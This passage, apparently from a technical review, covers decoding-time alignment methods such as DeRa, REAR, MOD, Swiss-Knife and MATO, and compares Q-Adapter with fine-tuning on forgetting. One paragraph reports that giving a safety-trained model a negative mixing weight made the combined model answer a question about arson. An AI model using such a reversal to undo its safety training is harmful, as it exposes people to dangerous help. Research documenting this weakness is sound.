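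Stronger alignment also reduced some other abilities. With the layer adapter on Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 82% at λ = 0 to 73% at λ = 1 and 66% at λ = 2, while truthfulness improved. On the second question of each MT-Bench conversation, the score fell from 7.53 at λ = 0.5 to 5.58 at λ = 2. In one case, the model solved a puzzle about parked cars, then answered a follow-up question about their colours by listing popular car colours.

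Zhu and colleagues blame the preference data, which contain only single questions and answers. More training on long conversations before DPO raised the score at λ = 2 to 7.06. But the data can't be the whole explanation, because full DPO on the same data scored 7.80 on second questions, and DeRa at λ = 2 scored 8.28. Training only one layer at the bottom of the network may have weakened the model's use of earlier text. A user can work around the problem by changing λ during the conversation. With λ = 2 for the first question and 0.3 for the second, the second answer scored 7.71.

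An experiment with reasoning models is closer to the company's problem because it adds a preference to a finished model. Zhu and colleagues trained the extra layer to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which normally reasons at length, give short answers. The results on the AIME 2024 maths problems were as follows.

| λ | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 55.0% | 11,224 |
| 0 | 51.7% | 10,576 |
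| 0.25 | 47.5% | 9,942 |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 8,718 |
| 0.75 | 11.3% | 712 |
| 1 | 11.3% | 619 |

As λ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the model switches abruptly from long reasoning to short answers, probably because an early token determines which kind of reply it writes. A slightly negative λ pushes the model away from short answers. It raised average accuracy on three maths tests by about four points, but this gain is uncertain because two of the tests have only 30 problems each.

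### Distilling a chosen mixture

Once a developer has settled on a value of λ, they can distill the mixture into a single model. In the second method from Zhu and colleagues, the mixture is the teacher and the reference model is the student. Training reduces the KL divergence between the student's next-token distribution and the teacher's. The finished student needs no second model, cache or pass.

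The experiment started with a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters and DeepScaleR, a version of that model that other researchers had improved with 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Distillation took 200 steps with 16 examples each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0% | 19.6% | 80.2% | – |
| DeepScaleR | 37.5% | 30.4% | 85.2% | 34% |
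| Distilled, λ = 0.5 | 38.3% | 28.8% | 83.7% | 17% |
| Distilled, λ = 1.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 85.2% | 37% |
| Distilled, λ = 2 | 37.5% | 28.3% | 85.0% | 42% |
| Distilled, λ = 10 | 29.6% | 25.0% | 81.6% | 51% |
| Distilled again, λ = 2 | 29.2% | 25.0% | 81.4% | 54.63% |

Modest extrapolation gave the best balance. At λ = 1.5, the student was at least as accurate as DeepScaleR on all three tests and used slightly fewer tokens. To get the 54.63% saving, Zhu and colleagues mixed the λ = 2 student with the reference model and distilled again. They describe this as no loss of performance, which is roughly true compared with the reference model, but the student was much less accurate than DeepScaleR on every test. A third round saved 60% of the tokens but cut accuracy on AIME 2024 to 14.6%.

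In theory, two rounds at λ = 2 should be equivalent to one round at λ = 4, but the second round shortened replies more than a single round at λ = 10 did. Errors in the first student evidently carried over into the second teacher.

This student learns the token-by-token mixture, including its approximation. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an objective for whole replies. The student writes its own text, and its reward is λ times the log-ratio of the teacher to the reference model, minus a KL penalty. The optimum is the exact mixture. In practice, researchers usually adjust each token without regard to later ones, which brings back the token-level rule. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) does this when it runs the method as a baseline at λ = 1.25. Even so, Yang and colleagues found that λ above 1 consistently beat plain imitation of the teacher.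 When they merged several specialist models into one student, the student outperformed each specialist in that specialist's field.

### One model with two prompts

*REAR* needs no training and no second model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, run the same model with the user's preference in the prompt and without it. The model with the preference plays the part of the aligned model, and the one without it plays the reference model. The score of a reply is

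**score(y) = (1 − λ) · log π(y | question) + λ · log π(y | question and preference)**

The program generates several replies with the preference in the prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, rather than sampling tokens from this mixture. Suppose reply A has a log-probability of −40 without the preference and −38 with it, while reply B has −35 and −34.5. At λ = 1, B wins. At λ = 20, the default, A scores 0 and B scores −25, so A wins because the preference raises its log-probability by 2, compared with 0.5 for B.

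Scoring whole replies avoids the token-level approximation because the soft values cancel. Ranking finished replies also makes a high λ less dangerous, since the program can only choose text that the model has written. The soft values don't fully cancel when Zhang, Wang and colleagues use the score in a tree search, which extends the best partial replies line by line. Partial replies can differ in how well they are likely to turn out, and the score doesn't account for this.

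The theory gives a reason to use the score, but little evidence that it measures the preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that the model with the preference in its prompt maximises a question reward plus a preference reward. In their proof, they define the preference reward as whatever is left after subtracting the question reward, so if the model misunderstands the preference, the misunderstanding becomes part of that reward.

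The table compares a single reply from Qwen2.5 7B with three ways of selecting from more text. In the "self-judged" column, the model itself rated 16 replies. Role-play scores are on a different scale from the others.

| Test | One reply | Best of 16, self-judged | Best of 16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| Implied preference, multiple choice | 71.5 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
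| Implied preference, written reply | 12.0 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Detailed custom instructions | 75.3 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Role-play | 2.97 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.03 |

The gains were clear on tasks that required respecting a preference, and small on custom instructions and role-play. REAR also helped when other conversation came between the preference and the question. After five such turns, the score for stated preferences was 13.3 with one reply and 29.9 with the best of 16, but after 100 turns both scores were below 6.

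As a control, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used REAR on maths problems. Telling the model to act as a rigorous mathematician raised accuracy from 74.6% to 82.6%, while telling it to act as a fiction writer left it almost unchanged at 74.8%. The gain therefore depends on the content of the preference, not just on having extra text. As with the other methods, too much strength does harm. Raising λ improved adherence to the preference but made the replies less helpful.

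REAR saves memory but slows generation. Choosing from 16 replies with REAR took 14 times as long as writing a single reply, compared with 23.5 times when a separate reward model rated them. The tree search took 48 times as long as writing a single reply.

### Which coefficients can change

A user can change a coefficient freely if training did not use it to produce any part of the formula. This is true of DeRa's two models and the layer adapter's two paths because each is a complete language model. In REAR, a program could even change λ after writing the replies, since it would only have to rank them again.

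The condition does not hold when training included the mixture. *LAPO* (2026) trains one model while averaging its logits with those of a frozen reference model, and samples the training replies from this mixture. The trained logits therefore compensate for the reference model's influence at one mixing weight, much as Q-Adapter's scores do.

| Coefficient | Can it change without retraining? | Reason |
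|---|---|---|
| λ in DeRa or the layer adapter | Yes | Both sets of logits come from complete models |
| λ in REAR | Yes | It only affects the ranking of replies |
| λ in a distilled mixture | No | The student has learned one mixture |
| Scorer weight *b*, with the average final reward | Yes | The average doesn't depend on *b*, though the rule is inexact |
| Scorer weight *b*, with the exact score | Only if the scorer predicts the whole distribution of rewards | The exact score has to be recomputed for each *b* |
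| Mixing weight in LAPO, α0 in Q-Adapter | No | Training used the combined output |

Another option is to train for a range of settings from the start. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model's output layer the desired level of risk as an input, so a single model covers the whole range. The paper compares this with mixing the logits of separate models trained at the two nearest levels, which needs two passes per token.

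A company that has already trained a Q-Adapter can still adjust the strength of the preference by keeping α0 fixed and applying DeRa's formula. The original aligned model serves as the reference, and the combined model replaces the aligned model in the formula. The program already computes both models' logits at every token, so mixing them adds almost no computation.

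## Combining several preferences at once

A company may want its model to be more cautious, concise and friendly at the same time. The formula for adjusting the strength of one preference extends to any number of preferences, provided a separate model has learned each one.

### Averaging log-probabilities averages the rewards

Suppose a developer trains several models from the same reference model, with the same entropy weight α but a different reward for each. At the optimum, each model's log-ratio to the reference model is its reward divided by α, up to a constant. A weighted average of the log-ratios is therefore the weighted average of the rewards, again divided by α. If the weights add up to one, the reference model cancels, and the best model for the reward w₁r1 + w₂r2 + … is

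**π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · …, rescaled to add up to one**

DeRa is the case of two models in which one is the reference model itself, with a reward of zero.

In the Wi-Fi example, the refusal, the hacking reply and the reply with a warning scored 0, 1 and 2 for helpfulness and 2, 0 and 1 for caution. With α at 1 and one model trained on each reward, the formula gives these mixtures:

| Weight on helpfulness | Refuse | Hacking app | Warning | Average helpfulness | Average caution |
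|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 7% | 12% | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 18% | 33% | 0.83 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 1.35 | 0.89 |

The even mixture suggests the hacking app 18% of the time, compared with 10% when the company added the two rewards at full strength. Averaging halves each reward's strength relative to the KL penalty. To get the full sum, a program must multiply the two models' probabilities and divide by the reference model's.

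As with DeRa, the aligned model can replace the reference model. The company could train one copy of the aligned model on caution and another on brevity, with the same penalty for moving away from the aligned model. Mixing the copies then averages the two new rewards and leaves the original reward at full strength. As before, the formula is exact for whole replies but approximate when applied one token at a time.

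### When the entropy weights differ

A model trained with a smaller entropy weight changes more for the same reward, so it counts for more in the mixture. If model *i* has mixing weight wᵢ and entropy weight αᵢ, the mixture's effective weight on its reward is wᵢ/αᵢ. If the developer of the cautious Wi-Fi model had used an entropy weight of 0.5 instead of 1, the even mixture would refuse 65% of the time instead of 49%, even though the mixing weights would be the same.

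Someone who knows the entropy weights can correct for this by making each exponent proportional to wᵢαᵢ. With entropy weights of 1 and 0.5 and equal wanted weights, the exponents become 2/3 and 1/3. The result is optimal for the even average of the rewards at an entropy weight of 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5. Anyone mixing models from different developers without knowing their entropy weights has to find the exponents by trial and error.

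Different starting models cause another problem because the reference models no longer cancel, which leaves a weighted geometric average of them in the mixture. The mixture is still the optimum for a KL-regularised problem, but one that penalises divergence from that average.

### The Pareto front

Each row of the table has higher helpfulness and lower caution than the row above it. When rewards conflict like this, researchers look for the Pareto front. An option is on the front if every option that scores higher on one reward scores lower on another. Among the three Wi-Fi replies, the one with a warning beats the hacking reply on both rewards, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0. The reply with a warning and the refusal are both on the front, because the first is more helpful and the second is more cautious.

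A weighted sum can't reach every point on the front. Suppose a fourth reply suggests only the library and scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 1.4 for caution. No other reply beats it on both, so it is on the front. But whatever the weights, either the refusal or the warning has a higher weighted score. A company that wants this kind of compromise needs a different rule, such as a minimum score for each reward.

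Each model in the table maximizes a weighted reward minus a KL penalty, so it may not be on the Pareto front for the two rewards alone. A model that always gave the warning would score 2 and 1 on those rewards, beating the last row on both. Papers that plot a method's "Pareto front" usually show the average rewards it achieved as the experimenters varied the weights.

### Multi-objective decoding

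In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the formula into a method called multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, the program averages the models' log-probabilities using the chosen weights and picks the highest-scoring token. The models must share a vocabulary but can differ in size.

They also derive the rule for penalties other than the usual KL divergence. Write *g* for the derivative of the function that defines the penalty. Up to a constant, the best combined model satisfies

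g(combined / πref) = w₁ · g(π₁ / πref) + w₂ · g(π₂ / πref) + …

For the usual divergence, *g* is a logarithm and the rule gives the weighted geometric average. For the reversed divergence, KL(πref ‖ π), the rule leads to a weighted harmonic average, which is lower when the models disagree. If two models assign a reply probabilities of 90% and 10%, the equally weighted geometric average is 30% and the harmonic average is 18%, before rescaling. The harmonic version omits a constant because computing it would require a sum over all possible replies. This omission changes the replies' relative probabilities, whereas with the usual divergence the constant only rescales the result.

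The penalty must prevent the trained models from giving any reply a probability of zero. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two models trained without a penalty. Each model always writes the reply its own reward scores highest, which the other reward scores at −1. A third reply scores 0.5 on both rewards and is the best compromise, but neither model ever writes it. Training would produce the same two models if a fourth reply were the best compromise instead, so no method of combining them can determine which reply is best. Total variation and chi-squared, two other measures of divergence, do not rule out zero probabilities when used as the penalty.

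The guarantee weakens when the models fall short of their optima. Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss, but the bound grows with the largest error in log-probability on any reply. An error of 0.05 per token adds up to 10 over a 200-token reply, and the bound on the mixture's KL divergence from the optimum is then at least 20, which is too loose to guarantee much.

The main test with three rewards used three versions of Llama 2 7B, trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and combined them with equal weights.

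| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Trained for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Average of the models' weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Shi and colleagues report that MOD improves on weight averaging by 12.8%, scoring 0.44 against 0.39. The percentage means little, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Adding one point to every score would shrink the percentage to under 4%. Weight averaging scored higher than MOD at three of the ten mixed weightings they tried.

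A more surprising result in the table, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the humour model and the harmlessness model each have a higher average than the combination. At all ten mixed weightings, at least one of the single models beats MOD on the weighted reward. This doesn't contradict the theory, because its objective subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. With three equal weights, each reward has a third of its strength, so the mixture stays closer to the reference model than the specialists do. A fairer comparison is to send each prompt to one of the three specialists at random, which would average 0.41. MOD's lead over that is small, but each of its replies can balance all three aims.

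In other tests with Llama 2 7B, MOD generally gave better trade-offs between summary quality and faithfulness than models retrained for each weighting, but worse trade-offs between harmlessness and humour. With several penalties, it usually beat weight averaging on helpfulness and safety. Shi and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B models for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity and averaged five quality scores. With the usual KL penalty, the mixture scored 59.5 and the best single model 59.0. With two α-divergence penalties, the mixture scored 1.2 and 0.5 points below the best single model. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, their code used the KL rule to avoid numerical problems, so those runs don't test the general formula.

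They also combined three finished models from the Tulu 2 family: a 7B model for coding, a 13B model for safety and a 13B model for general quality.

| Model | Reasoning | Maths | Toxic replies | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General quality, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
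| 75% coding, 10% safety, 15% quality | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

The last mixture was 8% to 33% better than the 7B coding model at reasoning, maths and coding, but it was worse than both 13B models at maths. The mixture with equal weights was worse at coding than any of the three models. Both mixtures beat all three models at reasoning. The theory doesn't cover this experiment, because models of different sizes can't share a reference model.

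The weights can also be negative, which reverses a reward. Shi and colleagues gave a model trained for helpfulness a weight of 2 and one trained for safety a weight of −1. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −12.0, and the mixture answered a question about arson. Anyone with the parameters of both models could do the same without training a harmful model.

### Making reward scales comparable

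When two rewards have equal weight, the one whose scores vary more among the candidate replies has more influence. If safety scores range over ten points and humour scores over one, safety decides almost every choice. In principle, the Bradley–Terry formula fixes a scale, because a one-point gap always means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring reply is preferred. But that scale measures how consistently people agree, not how much they care. In practice, the scale also depends on how long training ran, because further training can keep widening the gaps.

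In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove that a reward's influence on the ranking of candidates is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. Their system writes a reply in multi-token steps. A small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, proposes seven candidates for the next step. Three LoRA modules, trained with DPO for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then score the candidates. Each module is attached to a frozen 7B model, and its score is the average per-token log-ratio between that model's probabilities with the module on and with it off.

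The typical standard deviations within a batch of seven were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, honesty would have only about 9% of the influence. Swiss-Knife therefore normalises each module's scores within the batch:

normalised score = (score − batch average) / batch standard deviation

The method takes the weighted sum of the normalised scores, then compares candidates in pairs in a small tournament based on both this sum and fluency. It picks the winner at random, with higher-rated candidates more likely to be chosen.

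For the main comparison, Karmakar and colleagues used 120 prompts and seven sets of weights. A 32B Qwen model judged the replies for quality, safety and honesty. The summary score, F1, is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a method needs to do well on all of them to get a high F1.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
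| Frozen model, unsteered | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best of seven replies | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Weight averaging | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

Every method except Swiss-Knife did worse than no steering. MOD refused two-thirds of the prompts, which explains its high safety and low quality. Some of Swiss-Knife's lead over the frozen model may come from the small chat model that proposes the text.

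Turning normalisation off cut F1 by 0.217. Honesty fell most and safety hardly changed, as expected from their standard deviations. But the experiment removed normalisation everywhere, including where the program balances the tournament ratings against the modules' scores, so the ratings outweighed the scores by about 500 to 1. The three modules' unequal scales therefore explain only an unknown part of the drop.

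Even with normalisation, the weights controlled the scores poorly. The correlation between the weight requested for a quality and the score achieved was 0.21, not statistically significant. Asking for honesty alone gave an honesty score of 0.649, while two mixed settings reached 0.694. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the steering is weak. The method also generates only 2.1 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the frozen model.

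Normalising within a batch has a drawback for safety. It discards the size of the differences, so seven almost equally harmless candidates get as wide a range of scores as seven that differ greatly. If one candidate contains dangerous instructions and the other six are harmless, its normalised score can't fall below about −2.5, however dangerous it is, so a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh it. Karmakar and colleagues suggest rejecting candidates above a threshold of harmfulness before the final draw. Another remedy would be to measure each reward's standard deviation once, on a large sample of replies, and always divide by that number.

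### Predicting the weights from the prompt

In MOD and Swiss-Knife, a user or developer sets the weights. Few people know how much weight to give honesty relative to helpfulness, and the right balance may differ between a medical question and a birthday poem.

*Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network that reads the prompt and predicts the weights. The paper computes the training targets by scoring human-preferred replies with several reward models and applying softmax to each reply's scores. If a preferred reply scores 2 for truthfulness and 1 for helpfulness, the target weights are 73% and 27%.

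They used these weights to train a Qwen2.5 7B model on four rewards. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 50.4%, compared with 44.8% when trained with equal weights, and its win rate on Arena-Hard was 63.5%, compared with 44.2%. They didn't test mixing the outputs of several models, but MOD could use weights from the same predictor.

The targets may not reflect why people preferred a reply. A high truthfulness score shows that the preferred reply was truthful, but the rejected reply may have scored just as high. A reward model that gives high scores to everything also gets more weight on every prompt, which is the scale problem again. Liu, Xu and colleagues offer a theorem to show that predicted weights beat fixed ones, but it gives only lower bounds on how far each approach falls short of the best model. Even though the bound for predicted weights shrinks to zero with more data,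 the shortfall itself could still be large.

### Learning the weights from a few examples

Users may find it easier to judge a few pairs of replies than to choose numbers. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) build a reward model with 100 output layers, or heads, on one shared network. Each head fits the training preferences slightly differently. A user then labels a few pairs, and the program gives each head a weight proportional to exp(−number of mistakes). A head with one mistake gets about seven times the weight of a head with three.

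On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the original 2B model chose the better reply 88.4% of the time. With equal weights on the heads, accuracy was 87.1%. It fell to 86.5% with one labelled pair from each type of data. Five pairs per type only matched the original model, at 88.5%, while ten gave a clear gain, to 89.7%. An 8B model improved from 94.0% to 95.0% with ten pairs per type.

The method can't produce a preference that none of the heads has learned. With equal weights, the heads picked the more harmless reply in 50.9% of pairs. Labelled examples raised this to 57.7%, while fine-tuning on harmlessness data reached 73.3%.

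Lee and colleagues weight the heads of a reward model rather than language models. The result could rank finished replies or serve as a scorer, though it would have the same difficulty with unfinished text as ordinary reward models. The same update could also set the weights in MOD by giving more weight to the model whose log-ratios agree with the user's choices.

### Adjusting the weights during the reply

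Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, change the weights while the program writes. They also avoid training a model for each preference. Like REAR, MATO runs one model with a preference in the prompt and without it, and treats the log-ratio as the reward. It adds up this reward over the tokens written so far, giving a total Rₖ for each preference *k*, and sets

weight of *k* ∝ (user's initial weight) · exp(−Rₖ / τ)

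A preference with a lower total so far gets more weight. With equal initial weights and τ at 1, totals of 2 and 1 give weights of 27% and 73%. The program mixes the prompted versions with these weights and multiplies the result by a version with all the preferences in one prompt. It then takes up to 80 small steps that push the distribution further from the unprompted model's.

Luo, Vu and colleagues tested combining preferences on 945 questions, each with four preferences. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each preference. The table shows the average score and, in brackets, the average of each reply's lowest score. OPAD is an earlier method that steers the model with a single prompt containing all the preferences.

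| Model | Preferences in the prompt | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.07 (2.00) | 2.99 (1.88) | 3.23 (2.25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.97 (2.96) | 4.03 (3.10) | 4.08 (3.22) |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.19 (3.23) | 4.28 (3.39) | 4.30 (3.42) |

MATO led in every case, but was only slightly ahead of OPAD on Qwen3 8B. Changing the weights contributed only part of the gain. In a test with Qwen3 0.6B, keeping them at their initial values lowered the average score from 2.99 to 2.88 and the lowest score from 1.87 to 1.80.

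The weight formula limits how much the user's choice can matter. Suppose a user asks for 80% expertise and 20% simplicity. With τ at 1, the two weights become equal once the total reward for expertise is log 4, or about 1.4 points, higher than the total for simplicity. A single well-chosen word can add that much. The formula also gives too much weight to preferences that barely change the text. If the model is already polite, adding "be polite" to the prompt produces almost no reward, so the weight on politeness keeps rising. A higher τ reduces both effects but also weakens the balancing.

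MATO took 0.16 seconds per token and MOD took 0.12 in the same tests, but MOD first needed 131 hours of training. Luo and colleagues found that MOD responded more smoothly to changes in the weights on helpfulness and humour, though its scores were generally lower.

### The same algebra in image models

Image diffusion models can combine rewards in the same way. In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) fine-tune Stable Diffusion separately for each reward. At every denoising step, they take a weighted average of the changes that the fine-tuned models would make. For the trade-off between following the prompt and looking attractive, they report a Pareto front well above those of other methods, including weight averaging, and close to that of models retrained for each weighting.

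Their derivation shows where the method is approximate. The ideal change for a reward *r* points towards noisy images with a higher value of

log( average of exp(r / α) )

where the average is over the finished images that could follow. This is the same quantity as the exact score for an unfinished reply. It isn't linear in *r*, so averaging the values for two rewards doesn't give the value for the average reward. Cheng and colleagues replace it with the plain average of r / α, which is linear, and bound the error under some assumptions.

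Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become either of two pictures. The first scores 4 for attractiveness and 0 for matching the prompt, and the second scores 0 and 4. With α at 1, each reward's value is about 3.3, and so is the average of the two values. But either picture has an average reward of 2, so the true value of the combined reward is 2. The blend overrates the noisy image because it doesn't account for the two rewards favouring different pictures. Multiplying next-token distributions similarly fails to account for a conflict later in a reply. The error is small when the rewards vary little relative to α, or late in the process, when the noisy image already determines most of the picture.

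DeRaDiff, the image version of DeRa, has the same weakness. Defining a separate reward and KL penalty for every step would make mixing at each step exact. But that would change the problem being solved, and the result would match the original aim only if each step's reward correctly reflected the finished image.

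## How combination compares with fine-tuning

The main argument for leaving an aligned model frozen is that fine-tuning makes it forget. Testing this requires measuring both the model's existing abilities and its fit to the new preference, which Li, Zhang and colleagues did for Q-Adapter and four ways of fine-tuning the same model.

### Customising Llama to four domains

They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a dataset that sorts general instructions into four domains: academy, business, entertainment and literature. The preferred answers in each domain have their own style, and this style is the new preference. The four baselines also trained LoRA modules:

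- **Supervised fine-tuning** used only the preferred replies.
- **Replay** added the unmodified model's own answers to the same instructions.
- **DPO** used the preference pairs.
- **PPO** used a reward model trained on those pairs.

The table shows accuracy on five general tests after training on the academy data. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, and BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as to write more than 800 words.

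| Model | MMLU | MMLU Pro | GSM8K | BBH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama | 67.68 | 37.43 | 84.46 | 48.89 | 79.19 |
| Q-Adapter | 66.40 | 36.37 | 77.86 | 47.34 | 68.14 |
| PPO | 65.93 | 34.60 | 72.18 | 47.23 | 65.93 |
| Replay | 63.85 | 34.07 | 75.51 | 46.42 | 65.94 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.49 | 30.98 | 71.65 | 42.63 | 60.60 |
| DPO | 62.11 | 32.71 | 72.93 | 45.77 | 63.66 |

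Q-Adapter showed the least forgetting of the customised models, with the best score in 19 of 20 comparisons across the four domains. The exception was BBH in the business domain, where replay scored 0.2 points higher.

But Q-Adapter still forgot a lot. In the academy domain, it lost 11 points on instruction-following and almost 7 on maths. Its loss on instruction-following ranged from 8 to 12 points across the four domains. General knowledge fell much less, by about one point on MMLU. Losses of this size are unsurprising given that the explicit weight on the aligned model is only 0.01.

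Replay came closest to Q-Adapter overall. Averaged over the four domains, Q-Adapter led it by 1.7 points on MMLU, 1.6 on GSM8K and 3.8 on IFEval. IFEval has just over 500 prompts, so a two-point gap in a single domain could be chance, though Q-Adapter was ahead of replay in all four.

### Did it learn the new style?

GPT-4o judged how well each model's replies met the new preference by comparing them with the supervised fine-tuned model's replies. The win rates are corrected for length.

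| Method | Academy | Business | Entertainment | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Adapter | 55.59% | 53.84% | 63.77% | 58.20% |
| Replay | 54.57% | 49.61% | 46.66% | 53.57% |
| DPO | 53.93% | 52.59% | 46.27% | 52.59% |
| PPO | 53.38% | 42.48% | 56.70% | 51.48% |

Two other judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek chat model, also rated the academy and entertainment replies. Both ranked Q-Adapter first in both domains. In entertainment it led the next method by about 10 points with either judge, but in academy it led by less than half a point, which amounts to a tie.

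These win rates are hard to interpret because they are measured against the supervised fine-tuned model, and Li, Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the unmodified Llama beats that model. If a judge prefers Llama's original replies, any method that changes Llama less will win more often, even if it has learned less of the new style. The win rates would then partly measure retention again. Running the unmodified model through the same comparison would show whether this is happening.

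### From helpful to harmless

The second experiment resembles the company's problem more closely because it adds one trained preference to another. Li, Zhang and colleagues started with the helpful Llama they also used to test values of α0, and customised it on the harmless half of HH-RLHF. They had stopped its helpfulness training after one pass through the data because more passes caused severe forgetting.

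Q-Adapter did well on both preferences, again judged by win rates against supervised fine-tuning. Replay did about as well, and DPO did worse. The paper attributes replay's success to its training data, which contain replies with both traits. Replay's result is strong for such a simple method, which needs only the model itself and a list of prompts and produces a model that runs at normal speed. The comparison excludes PPO because its training on the harmless data was hard to stabilise.

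### How strong were the baselines?

DPO ran with the default settings of a standard software library. For Q-Adapter, the paper reports results for five values of α0 and six of β, but describes no similar search for DPO. DPO might have preserved more with a higher entropy weight.

The PPO run on business data collapsed, with GSM8K falling from 84 to 23 and IFEval from 79 to 10, so it is weak evidence about PPO in general. Excluding business, PPO averaged 64.4 on MMLU and 65.9 on IFEval, DPO averaged 62.4 and 62.7, and Q-Adapter averaged 66.5 and 68.3.

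The evidence for Q-Adapter has other gaps. All the experiments used an eight-billion-parameter model and a single round of customisation, AI judges made every preference comparison, and the tables have no error bars. Later papers do not appear to have used Q-Adapter as a baseline, so the evidence still comes from its developers.

A method can score well on retention because it has learned little of the new preference. A fairer test would train many models with each method and compare retention between models that learned the new preference equally well. Research on forgetting has since adopted this kind of comparison, though mostly for tasks with right answers.

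### Learning from the model's own replies

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with supervised fine-tuning and dozens with GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO improved performance on the new task while hardly changing the old abilities. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar gains but caused substantial forgetting, most sharply in maths.

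The KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted the amount of forgetting. A small experiment with images shows why the two methods differ. A network is shown a handwritten digit and is correct if it names any digit of the same parity. If the original network gives a picture of a 4 a 50% chance of being "4", 10% of being "2" and 40% of being an odd digit, then removing the odd answers and rescaling gives 83% for "4" and 17% for "2". Of all the distributions that are always right, this is the closest to the original, with a divergence of log(1/0.6), or 0.51. A network trained with "2" as the only label for this picture would also always be right, but its divergence would be log 10, or 2.30.

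Reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning fits its labels, however far they are from that model's outputs. In the image experiment, the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on labels with the smallest possible divergence, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

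This matters for combination because the divergence is measured on the model's outputs. If the pattern also holds for combined models, freezing the aligned model's weights gives no protection when the adapter pushes the outputs far from those of the aligned model. Measuring the divergence on the training prompts for both Q-Adapter and DPO would be an easy way to check whether it explains the difference between them.

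*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Q-Adapter also started from. Each row below is a separate training run on one task. "Loss" is the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, which include maths and safety, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Task trained | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
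|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

GRPO and REINFORCE both forgot little, though REINFORCE learned less. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO left the results about the same, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions, so the penalty was not the main reason for the low forgetting. Both algorithms train on replies the current model has just written, known as on-policy data.

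To limit forgetting, the replies used for fine-tuning have to be fairly fresh. When Chen, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on correct replies from the starting model, the models still forgot a lot. Generating new replies at the start of each pass through the data mostly fixed this and took less compute than full reinforcement learning. The replay baseline in the Q-Adapter experiments used only the starting model's replies, so a version with fresher replies may be stronger.

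### Does this apply to preferences?

Both studies rewarded answers that a program could mark right or wrong. Training on preferences requires a learned reward model, which the language model can exploit, and the collapsed PPO run shows how badly training can go. In the three domains where PPO worked, its advantage over supervised fine-tuning was 0.3 points on MMLU and 2.4 points on IFEval, much smaller than GRPO's.

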